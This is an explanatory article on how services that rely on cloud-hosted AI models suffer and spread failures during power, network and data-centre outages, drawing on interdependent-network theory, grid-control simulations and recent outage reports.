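# Cascading failures when AI-dependent services run on degraded infrastructure

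## How essential services come to depend on cloud AI, and how failures spread

Delivery companies, banks and electricity utilities increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on somebody else's computers. A large AI model needs costly specialised hardware, so most users rent it. Their software sends a question over the internet to a model in a provider's data centre and waits for the answer. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. This arrangement further connects services that already depended on one another. Data centres need electricity, the electricity grid needs telecommunications, and telecommunications need electricity. Engineers have long studied cascades in such systems, in which each failure helps to cause the next. Hosted AI raises the narrower question of whether relying on it makes partial and intermittent outages more damaging.

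Infrastructure operators move to the cloud for scalability, high availability and a lower cost of ownership, according to *Critical Infrastructure in the Multi-Cloud Strategy* (2026). A public service can come to depend largely on rented components. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) describes climate services that take open data from a public archive, reach AI models through commercial interfaces and run on the servers of a few large cloud companies. Often nobody records these dependencies. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that in regulated financial firms one department checks an AI system for accuracy and fairness while another plans for outages. The two rarely share a register, so the outage plan for an important service can omit an AI supplier that the service depends on.

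### One request, link by link

Suppose a motorway closes while a delivery firm has eighty vans on the road. The firm's dispatch software gathers the vans' positions, remaining parcels and promised delivery times, and sends them to a hosted model with a request for new routes. Six technical links have to work before the new routes reach the drivers. Each link is a dependency, meaning that one component needs another to function.

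The first link is grid power. If it fails, batteries power the servers while diesel generators start. A site's backup autonomy is how long its batteries and stored fuel can last. The second link is the data centre itself, with its cooling, storage and servers. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each made up of one or more sites and meant to fail independently of the others. The third link is the network, which has to carry the request in and the answer out, and in this case also reach eighty moving vans.

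The fourth link is the cloud's control plane, the software that starts, stops, places and configures everything else. If it fails, programs already running may continue for a while, but nobody can start replacements. Something similar happened in London on 20 October 2026, when a power fault took out one of Google's zones. Almost six hours in, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) reported that existing workloads were recovering but that customers might not yet be able to create new ones. A firm whose emergency plan was to start new servers there would have had to wait.

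The next dependency is the model, which itself relies on several components. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe the system they help run at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks a machine with spare capacity, and an inference engine on that machine computes the answer on graphics processors. The researchers reviewed all 156 high-severity incidents on the platform from April to June 2025 and traced about 60% to the inference engine, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Infrastructure such as faulty machines accounted for 20%, wrong model settings for 16% and operating mistakes for 4%. Another Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the main cause. The findings may differ partly because Ranganathan and colleagues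 count resource exhaustion in the engine as an engine failure. Either way, a model can stop answering while the power, building and network are all working.

The sixth link is the firm's own software, which has to check the routes and turn them into instructions for drivers. The staff come next, and they have two roles. A dispatcher may need to approve the new routes, so the request has to wait for that approval too. The same dispatcher may also be the fallback, which is whatever a service uses when its normal means fail, whether another site, a simpler program or people.

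### Four kinds of dependency

Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly supplied the standard vocabulary for such links in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). They sorted them into four kinds, and Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions and examples in its teaching material:

- Physical: one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station needs the railway that brings its coal, and the railway needs what the power station supplies.
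- Cyber: an infrastructure's state depends on information that arrives through an information network. Power grids depend in this way on computerised control systems.
- Geographic: one local event can disturb several infrastructures because they stand close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge do nothing for each other, but damage to the bridge can cut both.
- Logical: the link runs through something else, usually human decisions. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads, and the roads clog.

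The route request clearly involves the first two kinds of dependency, electricity into the data centre and information into the firm. The geographic kind is harder for the firm to see, because it depends on where other companies have laid their cables. Dependencies further along the chain are also harder to see. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, separate first-order dependencies, where an asset serves a user directly, from second-order ones, where it supports the user only through something else. The delivery firm has a first-order dependency on the company that hosts the model and a second-order one on the substation that feeds the data centre. It has a contract with the host but probably doesn't know where the substation is.

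Lewis and Petit also reserve "interdependency" for links that run both ways. Power and telecommunications are the usual example, since grid operators monitor and control their equipment over communication networks that themselves need power. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, started simulated failures in the American regions where severe power cuts recur most. Communication components then failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power buses, the junctions where lines meet. This is a simulation result, and the ratio depends on the modellers' rules for which components rely on which others. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a grid disturbance does most of its damage within the grid.

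### Three ways failures multiply

A dependency cascade spreads from supplier to customer, because when a component stops, whatever needs it stops too. The London outage spread this way from power to computing to banking. *Google Cloud* (2026), the German trade site speicherguide.de's account of Google's incident report, traces the outage to control logic that misread a voltage signal, which kept the emergency generators from starting when the power failed. The zone went down, and Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026) reports disruption at the banks that used it.

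Load shift occurs when a component fails and its work or power flow moves to its substitutes, which may overload them. If three data centres share a job equally, each running at 70% of capacity, and one fails, the other two would each need to run at 105% and would be overloaded. If each had been running at 60%, the remaining two could cope at 90%. The limit for three equal sites is two-thirds, and in general *n* equal sites can lose one safely only if each normally runs below (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. Load also shifted in London, where Google advised customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. According to the *Google Cloud* account, overloaded alternative zones noticeably prolonged the trouble. A site at risk of overload can refuse some demand so that it can keep serving the rest, which engineers call load shedding.

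In a common-cause failure, one shared cause makes several components fail together, even if they aren't connected to each other. The power line and the fibre cable both fail when the bridge goes, but neither brings down the other. Hosted AI adds shared causes that don't depend on location. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. They warn that a compromise anywhere in it can expose organisations that otherwise have nothing in common. A mistake would spread the same way. If a provider ships a faulty update to a hosted model that forty firms use, all their services that rely on it get worse at once.

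Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* distinguishes a cascade by the way each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. Dependency cascades and load shifts both fit this description. Common-cause failures do not, because one failure doesn't change the odds of the next, and they need a different remedy. Spare capacity at a second site helps against a load shift but not against a faulty update that both sites install.

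Simultaneous failures do not prove a cascade. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the AI assistants of three competing companies, all had trouble. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages are common but that all three rarely go down together. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause.

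Chance is a weak but possible explanation for several AI services failing at once. If each of three services were impaired 2% of the time, independently, all three would be impaired together for about four minutes a year on average, or one hour-long overlap every fourteen years. Longer overlaps suggest that the failures are connected, but don't show how. The event would be a common-cause failure if a shared supplier caused it, or a load shift if users left one broken assistant and overloaded the next. To call it a cascade, an investigator would need the order of the failures, a route by which one could cause another, and some reason to think the later service would have stayed up if the earlier one had. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same standard to far larger disasters, requiring separate explanations and evidence for a first failure and its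 spread.

### What an average leaves out

How much does a chain of good links cost in reliability? Suppose each of the six technical links works 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. The request succeeds only when all six work, so the chain's availability is

0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%.

In a year of 8,760 hours, a single link is down for about 8.8 hours and the six-link chain for about 52. A seventh link of the same quality would add nearly nine hours of downtime, unless the service can keep running without it.

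The assumption that the links fail independently is a strong one. If one shared cause always took down all six links together, the chain would be down for only 8.8 hours a year rather than 52, because the outages would coincide. But shared causes make a backup less useful. Two separate chains, each available 99.4% of the time, would be down at the same time for about 19 minutes a year if they failed independently, and for 52 hours if they always failed together.

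The figure of 52 hours also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. It could be one blackout of just over two days or eight and a half minutes every day, and a delivery firm would hardly notice the daily outages if they came at night. The figure doesn't show which customers are affected either. Most trouble with hosted models seems to consist of partial outages, in which some functions, places or users are still served. In the Microsoft data, about 96% of the serious incidents hit a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach one deployed model. The platform's average barely changes on such a day, while the customers behind that endpoint may have no service at all.

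In an intermittent outage, some requests succeed and others fail. Ranganathan and colleagues report that 2.72% of one customer's requests timed out in February 2025 and 0.47% in March, after engineers changed how the service handled long-running requests. If replanning the routes takes twenty calls to the model and timeouts are independent, about 42% of replans would have hit at least one timeout in February and 9% in March. In some of these timeouts, the model finished the work but the front end had already stopped waiting. The natural response is to retry, which usually succeeds, but each retry adds work for a service that may be short of capacity, so an intermittent outage can itself cause a load shift.

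Uptime figures also miss the failures Shelby describes, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. This can happen because the provider has changed the model or because conditions have drifted away from those it learned from. The service is then "continuously available and continuously wrong". Engineers call the state between working and failed grey failure, and Shelby holds that AI makes it the normal case. He argues this from how such systems work and offers no count of incidents. The Microsoft figures can't test this claim, since a general server error signalled about three-quarters of the serious incidents there, and a list of serious incidents would tend to leave out a silent decline.

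### Three views of the danger

Researchers and engineers draw three conclusions from chains like this one. The first is that coupling, the share of components in one network that depend on another, causes collapse. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) counts the integration of AI into infrastructure among the mechanisms that amplify risk. The second is that connected control prevents collapse, because a system that can detect a fault can route around it. The Microsoft engineers did this when they moved traffic off failing endpoints and shortened the disruption. The third is that the outcome depends on the capacity of the fallback, so Shelby wants firms to classify each AI dependency by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it. The first two views differ on whether an added connection spreads more failure than it prevents.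 People who hold the third doubt that the pattern of connections matters much once they know what the service can do without them. If the model becomes unavailable at eight in the morning, someone who fears coupling will look for what else needed it, someone who trusts connected control will expect another site to take over the request within seconds, and someone who holds the fallback view will check how many of the eighty vans two dispatchers can route by hand before nine.

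## The view that tighter coupling makes collapse more likely

The mathematical case against tight coupling comes from physics. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated the effect of random damage on two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and its control computers. Either network alone can lose most of its parts and stay connected, but the pair breaks apart abruptly after much lighter damage.

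### Two networks that need each other

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same large number of nodes. A node in A might be a power station and a node in B a control computer. Within each network, links that carry supplies or messages join nodes at random, and *k* is the average number of links per node. Separately from these links, each node in A is paired at random with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. Neighbours in A therefore usually have partners that are far apart in B.

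To keep working, a node needs a working partner. It also has to belong to its own network's giant component, the largest set of nodes that can still reach one another. A power station stranded in a small fragment counts as failed, even if nothing is wrong with it. The cascade runs like this:

1. A random failure removes a fraction 1 − *p* of the nodes in A, leaving a fraction *p*. Their partners in B stop as well.
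2. The losses break A into pieces. Every node outside A's giant component stops, and so does its partner in B.
3. The new losses break B into different pieces, because B has different wiring. Every node outside B's giant component stops, along with its partner in A.
4. This pruning goes back and forth until a round removes nothing more or no giant component remains.

A single random network keeps a giant component as long as *p* stays above a threshold of *p*_c = 1/*k*. Buldyrev and colleagues derived a threshold of about 2.4554/*k* for the coupled pair. With four links per node, the single network's threshold is 0.25, so it holds together until 75% of its nodes are gone. The pair's threshold is 0.614, so it collapses once about 39% are gone. A single network with the same 39% missing would still have about 54% of its original nodes connected in one piece.

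### Why the collapse is sudden

Let *S* be the fraction of the original nodes still working at the end. In a single random network, *S* solves

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)).

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link into the giant component. In the coupled pair a node needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket appears twice:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))².

When *S* is small, the bracket is roughly *kS*. For the single network, the right-hand side is then about *pkS*, which shrinks in proportion to *S*. Even a tiny giant component can therefore sustain itself, and *S* falls smoothly to zero as *p* falls to 1/*k*. For the pair, the right-hand side is about *pk*²*S*², so halving *S* cuts it to a quarter, and below a certain size the working part cannot sustain itself. At the pair's threshold, *S* is still 1.2564/*k*, or 31% of the nodes when *k* is 4, and slightly more initial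 damage takes it to zero.

Adding a third network coupled in the same way changes the square to a cube and lowers the pair's 39% to about 23%. This matters for hosted AI because it needs both electricity and telecommunications. The 2025 review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* adds that abrupt collapses become harder to anticipate as the number of fully coupled networks grows.

### The plateau before the fall

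The collapse is sudden in the sense that slightly more damage can trigger it, but it can still take a long time. Suppose *k* is 4 and the initial failure removes 40% of the nodes, just past the threshold. The equations give the share of nodes still working after each round of pruning: 53%, 43%, 39%, 36%, 34%, 33%, 31%, 30%, 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 18%, 11% and finally 0%. Between the sixth and tenth rounds, the losses are only about one and a half percentage points a round, so an operator watching those figures might reasonably conclude that the worst was over.

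*Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) explains the slow stretch, or plateau, by counting how many new failures each failure causes. At first the number is below one, because both networks are still well connected and absorb most of the damage. As they thin out, it rises to about one, and the cascade neither dies out nor grows. If the cascade continues, the accumulated losses eventually push the number above one and the networks collapse. Near the threshold, whether a cascade stops on the plateau or leads to collapse depends on chance. The plateau lengthens with the cube root of the number of nodes, so a network a thousand times larger has a plateau about ten times as long.

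Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) reproduced this behaviour in a laboratory experiment, described in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*. They stacked two thin superconducting networks with a layer between them that blocked current but let heat through. When a segment in one network changed state, it altered the heat reaching the other network and could make a segment there change too. They started with both networks in their ordinary resistive state and lowered the current to just below the critical value. The resistance stayed nearly level for thousands of seconds before dropping abruptly to zero, although the processes inside the device take a millionth of a second or less. During the plateau, each change triggered one other on average. Small samples, which gave off too little heat to couple the networks strongly, changed gradually.

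*From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports the same jump and the same long-lived transient states in a single superconducting network, where electrical links were short and heat travelled far. A single network can therefore behave this way if it has two kinds of link. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists in nature, but they don't show whether banks and data centres follow the same rules.

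Valdez and colleagues (2020) suggest in their review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, that a small intervention during the plateau might stop the cascade. Operators would first have to recognise the plateau, which could be hard because a partial outage that gets slightly worse each round looks much like one that is about to end.

### What independent nodes change

Real networks are rarely fully coupled. Some control computers have their own generators, and some power stations have a second means of communication. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a fraction *q*_A of the nodes in A depend on B, and a fraction *q*_B of those in B depend on A. Strong coupling still produced a sudden collapse. With weaker coupling, failures also spread back and forth between the networks, but the giant component shrank gradually to zero.

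This can require many independent nodes. If every node in B depends on A and the two networks have the same average number of links, the change happens at a *q*_A of about 0.208, so roughly 79% of A's nodes need independent support. With four links per node, B then shrinks gradually to nothing by the time about 54% of A's nodes are gone, and about a fifth of A's nodes still work without B.

Fewer nodes need to be independent if they are chosen carefully. In *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues (2011) studied two partly independent random networks with four links per node. About 40% of the nodes had to be independent if they were chosen at random, but only about 10% if the best-connected nodes were chosen. In networks made of several loosely joined clusters, it worked better to choose the nodes that lay on the most shortest paths between others, because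 those nodes hold the clusters together. Ganbold and colleagues instead based reinforcement priorities on where severe power cuts recur, and these differed from the priorities based on connection counts.

A service with a local fallback, such as a delivery firm that can switch to a simpler route planner on its own computers, resembles an independent node in the model. By staying up, such a node keeps its neighbours connected, and their partners stay up too. Part of the benefit goes to organisations that did not pay for it, so firms that consider only their own losses will probably buy too little protection. The benefit is greatest at well-connected services, which is a reason to protect a payment processor before a single shop.

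The model overstates the protection fallbacks provide, though, because it assumes that independent nodes never run out of fuel or become overloaded. A real site with eight hours of backup power is independent for eight hours, then becomes dependent again. Coupling can therefore rise during a long outage, when the networks are already damaged.

Geography is another reason to be cautious about Parshani and colleagues' result. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines networks laid out as square grids, where nodes link only to their immediate neighbours but may depend on partners anywhere. In these grids, any coupling made the collapse sudden. A grid survived the loss of about 41% of its nodes without coupling, but only about 17% with full coupling. Much of this effect is due to the distance between partners. Valdez and colleagues explain that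 even fully coupled grids fail gradually if partners lie within about eight steps of each other, because the damage stays local. Hosted AI tends to create long-distance dependencies, since a firm may get its answers from a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. For services tied to local infrastructure such as roads and power lines, a moderate share of independent nodes may therefore offer less protection than the random-network result suggests.

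### Links that share load

In the models so far, a link between networks only does harm, because it lets one node's failure stop another. But links can also carry load away from an overloaded network. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied such links in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* and found that a moderate number of them was best for each network.

The study used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load and fall on nodes at random. A node that fills up topples and sends one grain along each of its links, which may topple its neighbours. The main simulations had two networks of 2,000 nodes, each node with three links inside its own network and some chance of one link to the other. Raising that chance from 0.001 to about 0.075 made cascades that toppled more than half of a network about 70% rarer, but beyond 0.075 they became more common again.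 A few links between the networks let the neighbouring network absorb the overflow, but when there are many, the overflow returns and the neighbour's own cascades spill over too.

This optimum applies to one network's largest cascades. Small cascades became more frequent with every added link, and the largest cascades across both networks combined also grew. Most of that growth came from the new links' extra capacity, which let the system hold more load. When Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest joint cascades barely changed. The optimum also differed between networks of unequal capacity. In one simulation, it was a link chance of about 0.05 for the smaller-capacity network and about 0.3 for the larger.

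These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because Brummitt and colleagues did not vary coupling in the sense of *q*. No node in their model needs a partner to work. The closest equivalent in hosted AI is two providers agreeing to take each other's overflow. A modest version of this arrangement could spare each provider its worst failures, but cause more small disturbances and an occasional larger joint failure. The figure of 0.075 applies to these simulated networks and isn't a target for real ones. The sandpile model doesn't follow the laws of electricity, as Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't closely resemble a queue of requests to an AI model either.

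### Nodes that partly work

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, each node either works or fails, but most of the serious Microsoft incidents were partial outages. *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (İrsoy and Yağan, 2026) describes a model closer to those incidents. Each node performs two functions that share its resources, and it can lose one while keeping the other. One example is a server that runs AI inference on its graphics processors and data services in its memory.

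Suppose such a server can bear a load of 100 in each function, and each unit of load in one function uses half a unit of capacity in the other. With 70 units of inference and 40 of data work, the total load is 70 + 20 = 90 on the inference side and 40 + 35 = 75 on the data side. Other servers then fail, and 12 more units of inference arrive. The total inference load reaches 102, and the inference service fails. In an all-or-nothing model, the server would drop both services and push its 40 units of data work onto the surviving servers along with the inference work. If the server can fail partially, it keeps running the data service, whose total load falls to 40 because inference no longer uses any of its capacity.

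Across a whole network, İrsoy and Yağan found that this made the system more robust. One function could fail everywhere while the other kept working, and the two functions survived together over a wider range of initial damage. Oddly, a larger initial failure sometimes left more of one function working, because the other collapsed early enough to free capacity. Their equations assume that a failed node's load spreads evenly over all surviving nodes. That is a fair approximation when any server can answer a request, but a poor one when customers are tied to a region.

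Failed nodes in the original model never come back, so the model must be changed further to represent intermittent outages. Valdez and colleagues describe models in which nodes recover after a time. These networks can flip between a state in which most nodes work and one in which most do not. They can also show hysteresis, meaning that a failed network recovers only after conditions improve well beyond the point at which it failed. If hosted services behave this way, repairing the original fault may not be enough to bring them back.

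### Many services, few providers

In hosted AI, one network would be the services that use AI and the other would be the providers' computing capacity. That capacity is more concentrated than the model assumes. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on. Random, unrelated faults are unlikely to remove 39% of a large network's nodes at once, but a single failure at a provider that served 40% of the services could. If the rest of the model held, with four links per node, the remaining services would then fail too.

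The loss of that first 40% would be a common-cause failure, and it would do damage even if no cascade followed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers, shows mathematically that when many AI agents share one underlying model, part of the expected loss in bad outcomes remains no matter how many agents are used. A bank that runs ten agents on the same model has not spread that part of its risk. Shelby adds that an individual firm can neither see how many others share its supplier nor fix the problem with its own controls.

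The remaining 60% can follow only if the dependency runs both ways, which is true of only some AI-dependent services. It would be true of a utility that used hosted AI to run the grid feeding its provider's data centre, or of a haulier that used hosted AI to plan its routes and delivered diesel to the provider's generators. It is not true of a shop that uses a hosted chatbot, because the chatbot's failure there does not disrupt the provider.

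The model's treatment of hubs, the nodes with far more links than average, carries over better. In a single network, hubs make random failures easier to survive. Buldyrev and colleagues found the reverse in coupled networks. With the average number of links held fixed, the pair of networks could withstand less damage when links were distributed more unequally among the nodes. A hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail along with it. A few very well-connected nodes also leave many others with only one or two links, which makes them easy to cut off. The London outage shows that a hub can depend on something as obscure as a generator's control logic. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* lists several remedies, including making well-connected nodes depend on other well-connected nodes.

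Models that link each node to a single supporter fit hosted AI badly. In *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let each node have several supporters and compare rules for its survival. A node may need all of its supporters, need at least one, or tolerate losing a certain number or share of them. The delivery firm needs all six of its technical links to work, but it can arrange to need only one of several AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep a backup with another provider ready to take over. The backup helps only to the extent that the two providers fail independently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they have come to process information in similar ways. Two providers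 may also rent from the same cloud.

The sudden collapse depends most on the assumption that a node outside the giant component stops working, which is also the most doubtful assumption. It fits payments fairly well, since a bank cut off from the clearing network can't settle with other banks, but it fits route planning poorly, because a depot with its own planner can send out vans even if it can't reach the rest of the economy. Valdez and colleagues report that the collapse tends to become gradual in models where fairly small fragments can keep working. They also write that the original model cannot be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, and that Buldyrev and colleagues meant the Italian blackout of 2003 only as an illustration. A fragment of a grid with its own generators can keep supplying its customers, and operators sometimes split a grid deliberately to stop a cascade.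 Some models that calculate how power flows through the lines even give the opposite result, with connected control making blackouts smaller.

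## The view that connected control makes services sturdier

Power engineers doubt these network models because failures in a power grid do not spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a transmission line fails, the power it carried moves at once to the other routes between the generators and their customers. A line on one of those routes may then overload, possibly hundreds of kilometres away, where local equipment does not show what went wrong. A control centre that receives measurements from the whole grid can spot the overload and act before the second line fails. On this view, the communication links stop the cascade, although they appear as weak points in the coupled-network models.

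### How power finds another route

In the simplified equations that most of these studies use, the power flowing along a line is

*F* = (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/*x*.

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the phase angles at the two ends of the line, which measure how far the alternating voltage at each end is through its cycle. The symbol *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.

Suppose a power station supplies a city with 900 megawatts (MW) over three routes. All three have the same two ends, so a route with twice the reactance carries half the power. If the reactances are 1, 2 and 2, the routes carry 450, 225 and 225 MW. When the first route fails, the other two have to carry 450 MW each. If each can safely carry only 400 MW, protective relays disconnect them both and the city loses everything. A control centre that acted in time could cut the station's output and the city's demand by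 100 MW together. Each surviving route would then carry 400 MW, and the city would keep 800 of its 900 MW. (The example leaves out the margin that operators normally keep for such a loss.)

The second failure can be far from the first. In a model of the German grid in *Emergent failures and cascades in power grids* (2017), the loss of one line made six more fail, including two that were 394 km and 517 km away. Failures also spread over long distances in real grids. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues analysed 14 years of line outages at a North American utility in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (2015). They counted outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and started a new step within a cascade whenever more than a minute passed between outages. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended at the first step. In the others, the next outage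 was on the same line in 23% of cases, on a neighbouring line in 17% and further away in 60%. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles, measured along the lines, and an eighth covered more than 400.

Grouping outages by time will have linked some that were unrelated. The utility had a new cascade about every 18 hours, so an unrelated fault would follow within the hour roughly one time in twenty. These coincidences could account for up to a third of the cascades that appeared to spread. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) also found that overloads occur mostly near the original failure.

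The engineers' argument still holds, because it doesn't require every failure to jump. Even if cascades usually stay local, those that sometimes move 400 miles can defeat a controller that monitors only its own district. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) notes that long jumps make it hard to design local controllers that reliably stop cascades. It also shows that the grid's layout can limit how far failures spread. If a network consists of blocks that meet only at single junctions, a line failure that leaves the network in one piece cannot overload lines in another block.

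### The Polish grid experiment

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, tested whether the benefits of central control outweigh the risks of depending on communications. They modelled the Polish transmission grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. Because control networks tend to follow power lines, the researchers built the communication network by copying the grid's layout and randomly rewiring a tenth of the copy's links. They coupled a share *q* of the grid's nodes to communication nodes, varying *q* from 0 (no remote control) to 1. They placed a single control centre at the communication node that lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes.

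Each run began with the random loss of a share of the grid's nodes. In the main comparison this was 5%, or about 119 nodes. The model then repeated four steps until no line was overloaded or 30 simulated minutes had passed:

1. If the damage has split the grid into islands, each island balances its supply and demand. Generators can adjust by up to 5% of their rating, and if that isn't enough, some customers lose supply or some generators disconnect.
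2. The model recalculates the flow on every line.
3. The control centre collects measurements from the nodes it can reach and orders cuts in generation and demand.
4. If any line is still overloaded, the worst one disconnects.

In the third step, the centre looks for the cuts that minimise

(demand cut) + 100 × (overload remaining),

so relieving a line nearly always takes priority over keeping customers supplied. It can reduce generation and demand but never raise them.

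Korkali and colleagues compared three designs:

- Ideal: the communication nodes have backup power that outlasts any blackout.
- Intermediate: a communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost supply. If half the demand is gone, the node has a 50% chance of failing. This stands for batteries with limited charge.
- Vulnerable: a grid node's generators and customers disconnect as soon as its communication node fails.

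Korkali and colleagues measured success as the chance that at least half of the original demand still had power at the end, estimated from 1,000 random failures for each setting. This chance rose steadily with *q* in the ideal and intermediate designs, where full coupling was best, but fell steadily in the vulnerable design. They also ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model, which tracks only connections, on the Polish layout. More coupling was worse in that model whatever the size of the initial failure, so the best value of *q* was always zero. A moderate amount of coupling was not best in any of these models, although it had been in Brummitt and colleagues' sandpile model.

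The same contrast appeared in four artificial networks of equal size, from a square lattice to a network with large hubs. Compared with no communications, full coupling helped all four in the intermediate design and hurt them all in the connections-only model. The lattice was always the weakest and the network with hubs the strongest, while the real Polish layout did only slightly better than the lattice.

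The ideal design is almost guaranteed to succeed because its controller has perfect measurements, picks the best available cuts, and uses communications that no blackout can reach. Each extra link therefore adds an option without adding a risk. The intermediate result is more informative because coupling helped even though a blackout could disable the communications the controller needs.

How much coupling harms the vulnerable design depends on the measure. The earlier version of the study, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), also calculated the average share of demand still served, and by that measure coupling made the vulnerable design only slightly worse.

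### Stopping or carrying on

The harmful design differs from the helpful ones mainly in what a component does when it loses its signal. In the ideal and intermediate designs, a generator that loses contact with the control centre keeps running. Its local controls still respond to the grid's frequency, but nobody can order it to help with a distant overload. In the vulnerable design, the generator stops running. In the study's methods section, this is the only change from the intermediate design. But according to one figure caption, every local power failure in the vulnerable design also knocks out the communications, in which case weaker backup would explain part of the harm.

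The same AI tool can fall on either side of this line. Suppose a hosted AI dispatch tool monitors the three-route grid and orders the 100 MW cut when the first route fails, which happens once a year. The tool depends on a chain of six links like the one described earlier, so it is unreachable 0.6% of the time, or 52 hours a year.

If the power station keeps running when it loses the signal, the city loses power only when the route fails while the tool is unreachable. If those two failures are independent, that happens about once in 170 years, compared with once a year without the tool. If the station's software instead shuts it down whenever the signal disappears, the city is without power for 52 hours a year, even though the AI model, its accuracy and its uptime are the same.

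The route failure and the loss of the tool may not be independent, since a grid fault could also cut power to the data centre or the network connecting to it. In the worst case, the tool would be unavailable every time the route failed. A station that carries on without it would then return to one blackout a year, which is no worse than having no tool.

The delivery firm faces the same choice. If the drivers' phones keep the last routes when the model stops responding, the eighty vans can continue on slightly outdated routes, but if the app locks until new routes arrive, they have to park. The vans can carry on only for a limited time, because a route plan from ten minutes ago is much more useful than one from yesterday. Some equipment ought to stop when it loses its connection. A driverless lorry that loses its guidance on a motorway can't safely continue for long, so a design that stops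 may be the only acceptable one, even though it suffers most from coupling.

Hosted AI is also at a disadvantage compared with the control systems in the Polish experiment. Korkali and colleagues point out that utilities' emergency control schemes run over the utilities' own fibre, microwave and telephone links rather than the public internet, and that most of the communication nodes have batteries. A utility that moved the same functions to a distant data centre would need equally dependable links to keep the benefit.

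### Control that protects its own power supply

Control can help even where equipment stops working when it loses its control signal. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, assumed that in a grid under stress, any power node that loses control fails. They simulated random grids and communication networks, with a fifth of the communication nodes acting as control centres.

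Simple load shedding did badly because it cut demand wherever that relieved the lines, which sometimes removed power from the communication nodes that controlled the generators. The generators then failed too, and the grid could not survive losing more than 10% of its nodes.

Parandehgheibi and colleagues proposed a two-phase policy. The controller first excludes the nodes that cannot be saved because they have lost every path to a generator or control centre, or have lost the partner they depend on. It then searches for the smallest cut in demand that keeps every line within its limit and every remaining communication node supplied with power. This policy served nearly as much demand as a grid without such dependencies could. A controller can therefore avoid much of the harm if it accounts for which customers its own signals depend on.

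A utility that used hosted AI would need to know which substations feed the provider's data centre and keep them supplied. Doing so could leave less power for other customers. In the main simulations, communications accounted for only a ten-thousandth of total power demand, and the grid served fewer customers when communications needed more. Control computers use little power, but a control program in a commercial data centre shares a site with much larger loads.

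A data centre that can reduce its own demand would ease the problem. In December 2025, National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* sent more than 200 simulated grid events to a London data centre over five days. Software cut demand by up to 40% while critical work continued. According to National Grid, the trial covered a cluster of 96 graphics processors and cut demand by more than a third in under a minute. This evidence is promising, but it comes from a small cluster and simulated events.

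### What AI has changed in control rooms

The clearest measured benefits of AI in grid operation come from forecasting. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) describes a system that Britain's grid operator uses to predict solar output from satellite images and weather forecasts. In tests on 2021 data, the operator's existing model had an average error of 650 MW for national output, compared with 233 MW for the first new model and 190 MW for a later one. In a separate comparison with another forecast in use, the new system made errors of a gigawatt on 5% of days, compared with 23% for the other forecast.

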